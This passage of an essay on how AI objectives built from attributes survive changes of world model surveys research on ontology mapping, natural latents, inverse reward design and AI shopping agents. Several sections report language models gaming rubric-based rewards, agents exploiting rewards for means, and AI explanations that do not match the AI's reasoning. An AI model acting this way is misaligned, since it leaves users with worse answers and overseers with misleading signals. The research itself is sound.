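De Blanc looks for a function φ that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the old states, and for a second function that translates in the other direction. The value of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities φ gives. With a good pair of functions, the agent can translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as by predicting directly. A state and its translation should also lead to nearly the same observations. A program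 searches for the pair with the smallest total error.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It treated the new middle position as a roughly even chance of being in the old second or third. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

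De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search found several solutions that no small change would improve, and he reported the best of ten runs.

Because this design assigns every new state an average of old utilities, no new state can be valued above the best old state or below the worst. In the example with goods A, B and C, the buyer's best bundle had a utility of 625 before the launch and 900 after it. An agent that translated the new bundle into a mixture of the bundles she could afford before could not value it above 625. Lancaster's function could, because it was defined over amounts of characteristics rather than over the options she had.

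The other limit is that φ depends on how well the models predict each other and ignores what matters. Suppose the old model has one state in which a distant stranger is happy and another in which she only looks happy, and both lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way. A translation that swaps the two states fits as well as the correct one, but it gives each state the other's utility.

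### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given almost unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

LessWrong's *ontology identification* considers hypothetical programmers who attempt this knowing about atoms but not nuclei. In their agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bound to it. The map a counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6, and V is that count. Physicists then discover that atoms have parts. The best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, so the old map counts no diamond anywhere.

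If its programmers let the agent consider only worlds in which atoms are basic, it may conclude that an enormous computer, built from atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera, because that is the simplest such world that fits the new experiments. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

Common sense suggests a new map, in which a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus and its electrons, and two atoms are bound when they share electrons. More diamond is still better, so V does not change. To this extent, the example supports the proposal.

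But the new map must either count carbon-14 as carbon or exclude it, a choice that the old model never raised. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, while those of carbon-14 have eight. Suppose the agent can make a diamond from 1,000 atoms of ordinary carbon or from 1,100 atoms of carbon-14. The agent should make the second diamond if the map counts both kinds, and the first if it counts only ordinary carbon. The old V can't settle which atoms to count, because it takes the count as given. Even people who have thought about the problem can settle this differently without meaning to. The definition in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, but a suggestion on LessWrong to search a new model for things made of six each of three smaller things would exclude carbon-14.

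LessWrong compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. Someone who values persons, and thinks of each person as a whole, may learn that minds consist of parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts but lack complex language. Mapping "person" onto those parts is then a moral decision, because the definition she chooses also determines whether chimpanzees count.

New technology can split an attribute in the same way without any new physics. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes an AI that learns to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Once AI systems can invent convincing explanations that do not match their reasoning, an explanation can be clear but false, and the original value does not distinguish it from a true one.

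Some attributes may have no counterpart in the new model. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who cares whether ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, no a′ can represent how happy they are. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an AI has to share people's concepts before it can share their values, because what people can value depends on the concepts they use.

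Economists rarely face this difficulty. When mini-milk was introduced in Danish shops, "percentage of fat" kept its meaning, and a laboratory could measure it as before. An ontological crisis can remove such attributes, so the precedent is strongest when the new model adds states but keeps the old concepts, as in the longer corridor.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for the other cases. If something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value what it consists of. Someone who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on valuing warm rooms. But if she had always treated the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as the same thing, she has to decide whether both keep their value. The article presents this default as a recommendation rather than a requirement of logic, since an agent that stopped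 caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent. So V and the new physics are not enough to determine a′.

### Defining attributes by appearance or function

One way to avoid these choices is to define attributes only in terms of the agent's possible observations, which do not change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the agent's sensors. An agent that wants its camera to show diamonds can satisfy that goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

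One suggestion on LessWrong is to ask for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This works only if the agent's model represents causes in a way we can recognize. The request may also be ambiguous, since a picture of a diamond could be caused by a diamond or by another photograph.

A programmer could also define diamond by its structure, as a material whose parts are each bound to four similar parts. She would not have to know what the parts consist of, and a program could search for the pattern again each time its model changed. But silicon crystals have the same pattern, so they would also fit the definition. A looser description is more likely to still apply after the model changes, but it also covers more things that nobody had in mind. Economists make a similar trade-off when they describe a computer by the time it saves instead of its processor speed.

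### Concepts that other learners would find

Perhaps some concepts will appear in any good model of the world. John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, an AI's new model will probably contain something close to the old attributes.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is sure to carry over. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

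- someone who knows the latent can learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other;
- someone who looks at either part alone can work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. A sample from any region gives almost the same temperature, and once Alice knows it, she can learn almost nothing about how the molecules move in one region by observing those in a distant region.

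If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows Bob's latent can calculate hers, provided that Bob's also explains everything the two parts have in common. Her latent can be read from either part, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of either part as his latent, so Alice can be sure of recovering hers only if it can be read from each part alone.

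The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches usually agree. Someone who knows the first 1,000 flips has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the second batch (a fair coin toss has one bit). The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

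For de Blanc's temperature agent, this means that if the new model agrees with the old one about two distant regions of gas and accounts for what they have in common, the new model's states determine the temperature, so a′ exists, though someone still has to find it. But Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist. For example, the sincerity of a stranger's smile may leave no trace outside her own head, in which case no two separate parts of the world would both reveal it. Even when an old concept carries over perfectly, people may want to revise it once they learn of a distinction it doesn't make, as with carbon-14.

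Neural networks provide some evidence on how common shared concepts are. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that increasingly capable networks converge on the same representation of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were close neighbors, but not on how close.

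*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also compares models on the shortest set of links that joins all the items. More capable models agreed more about these links too, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbors. But agreement fell when the distances also had to match, and the stricter this requirement was, the less agreement grew with capability.

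V depends on the amounts of each attribute, so agreeing about which things are alike is not enough. Two systems could agree that a white lie is more like tact than like fraud but disagree about how dishonest it is, and so make different choices when honesty conflicts with kindness. Similarly, the two capability scales for language models ranked the models almost identically but implied very different falls in price.

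The evidence is weakest for unfamiliar cases, which matter most here. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the best models represented matter in similar ways. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. These representations were similar partly because they had lost the same distinctions, so their similarity isn't evidence of a shared concept. The models could also have converged on familiar cases because they were trained on similar data, all of it shaped by human instruments and interests.

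### Who judges the outcome?

In economics, the person who makes the forecast is different from the person who makes the choice. When the economist believed that good C gave (3, 3) per dollar but it actually gave (2, 2), the buyer saw its true attributes and bought none, so his mistake did not harm her.

Suppose an AI shops for her with the same mistaken map. It spends her $10 on good C and gets (20, 20), which has a utility of 400, when the older goods would have given her 625. The AI calculates a utility of 900, so its calculation doesn't reveal the mistake.

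Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what V represents. If V is what the AI itself values, a strange a′ gives the AI strange goals, but those goals can't be mistaken. The economic precedent applies if V is an estimate of what people value. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. On this definition, the AI's calculation is a forecast of her judgment, and her judgment is the standard for whether it is right, as the buyer's is in a market.

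*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that AI alignment already relies too much on economics, especially the assumption that people's behavior reveals their values. Economists who estimate taste weights make this assumption too. It does less harm in a market, because a buyer can still act on whatever the economist's model leaves out. When an AI acts in her place, she loses that protection unless someone consults her.

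LessWrong recommends that an AI unsure how to reinterpret its goals ask its programmers rather than average over the possible meanings as de Blanc's φ does. But the AI's concept of "programmer" can also fail when its world model changes. If it learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

People's answers are also less reliable than a buyer's experience of a product. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. If one world contains a genocide in a distant country that the pictures don't show, she will not rank that world lower. If she ranks worlds lower when she sees mass graves on the news in them, the AI may conclude that she only minds hearing about genocide.

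The AI could instead describe its plan and ask the person to approve it, but the plan may involve things she has no concept of. Someone who lived before modern science could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering until it was explained to her, and the explanation might have shaped her answer, as the newspaper articles may have shaped the answers in the interviews about the electric car.

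## How have attribute-based objectives behaved in AI systems?

Researchers were giving AI systems objectives of this kind well before de Blanc wrote about ontological crises. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Both of them could drive, but neither thought he could write down the right weights. They therefore assumed that the reward for a state s has the form

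R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) lists the state's features, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and w lists the unknown weights. This is a characteristics model of driving, with φ as the characteristics map and w as the driver's taste weights.

One driving program records how much of each feature an expert driver gets in total over time, then searches for a way of driving that gives the same totals. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, two drivers with the same totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The program can therefore do as well as the expert without learning her weights. This is enough on the roads where she drove, but on a new kind of road her totals may be impossible to match, and the program would need the weights to determine what to give up.

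If φ leaves out a feature, the program may do worse than the expert, but by an amount at most proportional to the largest error the omission causes in any state's reward. This guarantee is weak if the missing feature greatly affects the reward.

### Terrain the designer forgot

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that meets something its designer never considered. The designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. In one version, she gives it weights of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, which work well on her training map. The robot then moves to a map where 5 percent of the squares are lava. If it takes Alice's weights literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

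Lava is a new characteristic here, and its missing weight is like k, the unknown value that Ana would place on radio. A weight of zero is only a guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat Alice's weights as evidence about what she wants. Their robot considers many possible sets of true weights w and judges how likely each one is by Bayes' rule:

P(w | Alice's weights) ∝ P(Alice's weights | w) × P(w)

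The first term on the right is high if a robot that followed Alice's weights on the training map would do well according to w. Two sets of weights that differ only in the value of lava get the same score, because the training map has no lava. The robot therefore stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

The robot then chooses the path with the best worst-case score across the weights it still considers possible. Suppose the direct path loses 4 points for travel and crosses one square of lava, the detour loses 10 points for travel and avoids the lava, and a square of lava may be worth −50, 0 or 50 points. The worst score is −54 for the direct path and −10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

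The worst case depends on the baseline that counts as zero for each feature, and this baseline is usually arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several baselines, and the best was the feature totals the robot would have collected on the training map.

On simple maps the robot reliably avoided lava. It also mostly avoided lava when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target and Alice's weights applied to those labels. The robot then had to find weights on the raw readings that matched the behavior her weights would produce, and also judge how uncertain those weights were. Finding matching weights is much harder in this case than when Alice's weights apply to the readings directly, because the labels are not a weighted sum of the readings.

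One drawback of the method is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Similarly, a shopper this cautious would never have bought a radio when radios were new. The method also fails if no set of weights on the available features can express what Alice wants. For example, if the robot records terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weights that penalize only lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would eventually have to ask its designer about such cases.

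### Omitted attributes that compete for resources

Alice's robot harms itself only if lava is in its way. An omission is more dangerous when neglecting the missing attribute frees resources for the listed ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that, in a world where every attribute uses up some limited resource, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level if the AI's optimization settles on a final state. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the AI could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase a listed one.

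The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers list only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose the four levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and the system shifts resources evenly:

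| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Listed total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true total rises, as the system's designers hoped. Anyone who tested the system only up to the midway point would conclude that the two-item list was good enough.

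The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. In general, the paper proves that true utility eventually drops below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before.

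Omitting a characteristic does less harm in a demand forecast than in an objective, because a forecast doesn't change the products. Leaving peanuts out of Conlon and Mortimer's data, for example, did not remove them from Snickers bars. A price index can be nearly accurate without an important characteristic, as Ehrlich and colleagues' index for memory cards was without memory size. But a manufacturer who designed cards to score well on the remaining characteristics would have had a strong incentive to reduce the memory. Buyers would soon have noticed and bought other cards. An AI that pursues a short list of attributes faces no such check unless people build one.

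The paper considers two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change any attribute the designers have not listed. In the example, diversity and well-being would stay at 7, which would leave no spare resources, so the total would stay at 16. The other is to let people revise the list as the work proceeds. The paper shows that combining the two reaches the best possible state. In each round, the designers list the attributes currently worth most and least relative to the resources they use, and the AI leaves the others unchanged. Revenue would rise from 1 to 5 while diversity fell from 7 to 5. Engagement and well-being would then change in the same way, bringing the total to 20.

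The designers can revise the list in this way only if they know what they left off it. They would know if they had omitted well-being because it was hard to measure, but not if they had never thought of it. The first remedy has a similar difficulty, since the AI has to leave alone many things that nobody has named.

An objective can also fail by including something that is only a means, like Miriam's vaccination. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can do great damage. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal but then needs about 1,000 steps to reach it again, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If its designers also give it 5 points for each step it spends in the state just before the goal, it earns far more by staying there and never reaching the goal.

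### Rubrics for language models

Developers now train language models on *rubrics*, which are lists of named criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses several weighted criteria for each prompt and treats the familiar check against a known correct answer as a rubric with one criterion. A common formula for the reward is

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and s₁ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, so it fills in the characteristics map.

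The main alternative is a single learned score for the whole answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues for rubrics because a single score doesn't show which parts of an answer are good, and learned scores cannot reliably separate excellent answers from good ones. It also cites a proof that any fixed, finite list of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. The survey uses this result to argue against single scores, but the result applies just as much to a fixed rubric.

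*Rubric Dropout* (2026) provides some evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Every 20 training steps, it tested the model on tasks unlike those it was learning from. Two judges graded each answer, the one used in training and a stronger one from a different family of models. The stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, even while the training judge's scores were rising. Naming the criteria therefore did not prevent the model from learning to raise the training judge's scores without giving better answers. Because the test compares two judges, it does not show whether a single learned score would have failed sooner.

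Better judges solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they compared answers without it. A model can raise its score by adding material that meets the rubric's criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant and concise. This looks like a mild case of the recommendation system's problem, because each addition makes the answer longer.

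The weighted sum also causes problems. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a model can meet the easy criteria and skip the one that matters. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 1 point each for a polite tone, a summary of the symptoms, a warning about side effects and a suggestion to see a doctor, and 3 points for the correct dose. An answer with a dangerous dose can still earn 4 points out of 7. The paper proposes grouping the criteria and giving a group's points only to answers that meet all of them. With all five criteria in one group, the dangerous answer earns nothing.

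Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, instead trained models on one group of criteria at a time. On a medical benchmark, this worked better than fixed weighted sums for models of four sizes. Both results suggest that simple addition, which made Lancaster's model convenient, is a poor way to combine criteria once a system maximizes the total.

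Other researchers change the list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a different random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and their weights during training in response to the model's mistakes, which is similar to the remedy of updating the objective as the AI works.

### Finding an old feature in another model

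For an AI's values to survive a change of world model, someone has to find the old attributes in the new model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models of different sizes in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Researchers can often detect a feature of a text by applying a simple formula, called a probe, to a model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear map, plus a constant, between the internal activity of two models and used it to transfer probes between them. The transferred probes worked well, as did transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a feature. The fitted map served as an automatic way to find a′, the new characteristics map. Features concerning meaning transferred noticeably differently from those concerning the structure of a text.

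*Less is Enough* (2026) tested three models from different families. The researchers looked for features that a model's training data did not cover and generated new examples to fill the gaps. Examples based on the Llama model's features improved all three models, and Qwen2-7B gained more from them than from examples based on its own features. The families therefore seem to share some features, though which ones a researcher finds depends on the model she examines.

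These are probably the closest measurements so far of whether an attribute survives a change of ontology, but they fall well short of testing it. The models had learned from similar human writing, so each was likely to have some version of the other's concepts. This makes the comparison closer to de Blanc's longer corridor than to a physicist's discovery that atoms have parts. A probe can also detect a feature correctly in ordinary text but fail on unfamiliar cases where the old and new concepts no longer apply to the same things. Neither study gave a system a goal defined in terms of a feature, moved the feature to another model, and checked whether the second system still made the right choices.

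Further training changes a model less than replacing it does, but it can still alter what the model favors. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, questioned 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked for recommendations and then for a single pick. The most common answer differed between the two prompts in 26 of the 42 categories.

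Parikh traced this pattern through three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Training on example answers mostly did not change the picks. The next stage, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, made the three models 24, 11 and 16 percentage points more likely to choose the picked brand over the better-known one. Yet among 260,000 pairs of answers used for one model, Parikh found only three in which the better answer named the picked brand in response to a request for advice. Parikh suspects that the models acquired the preferences of the other models that judged the answers. If so, developers can unintentionally change a model's preferences with data about something else.

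### The taste weights of AI shoppers

Researchers can estimate a language model's taste weights from its choices, as economists do for human buyers, even though nobody specified those weights. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. They randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, badges and positions on the page, and fitted a logit model to the purchases of three language models. The table uses their estimates to show how much a seller could raise a product's price after each change without making the language model less likely to buy it.

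| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |

All three models favored low prices and high ratings, as a sensible buyer would, but the weight they gave these attributes varied widely. The last row of the table shows the effect of position, which has no bearing on what the buyer would receive. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position did not significantly change its effect.

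How often a model chooses a product may not show how strongly it responds to a sales message. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added a sales message to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. In six conditions, the product with the message won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to offset the message ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

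The wording of a description can also change how much a model values an attribute. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms. Llama 3.3 70B valued access to the hotel club at HK$1,874 a night, compared with HK$437 for people in an earlier study. When the researchers removed a clause that mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, the model's figure fell to HK$864. Some of this drop could be reasonable, since the shorter description mentions fewer benefits. Several smaller models behaved as if they preferred higher prices, so their choices gave no usable weights. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also reports that smaller and older models have less consistent preferences.

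As shopping assistants, these models rightly adjust to the user but often go too far. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 treated an extra 0.1 stars as worth a 68 percent higher price when its instructions told it to ignore position. Adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" reduced this to 5 percent. In the hotel study, the researchers described a business traveler whose company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied that club access was worth more than HK$92,000 a night, although the most expensive room cost HK$3,200.

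In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that the effects of user descriptions were closer to all-or-nothing than to small adjustments. They tested 17 models on pairs of products and gave the same pairs to human participants. The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price |
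|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, ratings became much more important relative to price. These effects depend on which products the researchers paired, so they are not pure taste weights. When both products had the same rating, a lower price added 75.5 points for GPT-5. A weighted sum can produce some of this increase, since price matters more when little else separates two products. But in another test, much larger differences in price or rating had only modest effects, which suggests that the models sometimes just check which product is cheaper or better rated. Weights estimated from such choices would poorly predict choices at prices or ratings outside the tested range.

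Over shorter periods, taste weights can be stable. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment after about seven weeks and found no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. During the project, however, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The new version favored the top row, whereas the old one had slightly favored the bottom row. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the products had not changed. The estimates for this upgrade cover only position effects, so the shift in purchases could reflect new weights on price and ratings, new preferences for particular products, or both.
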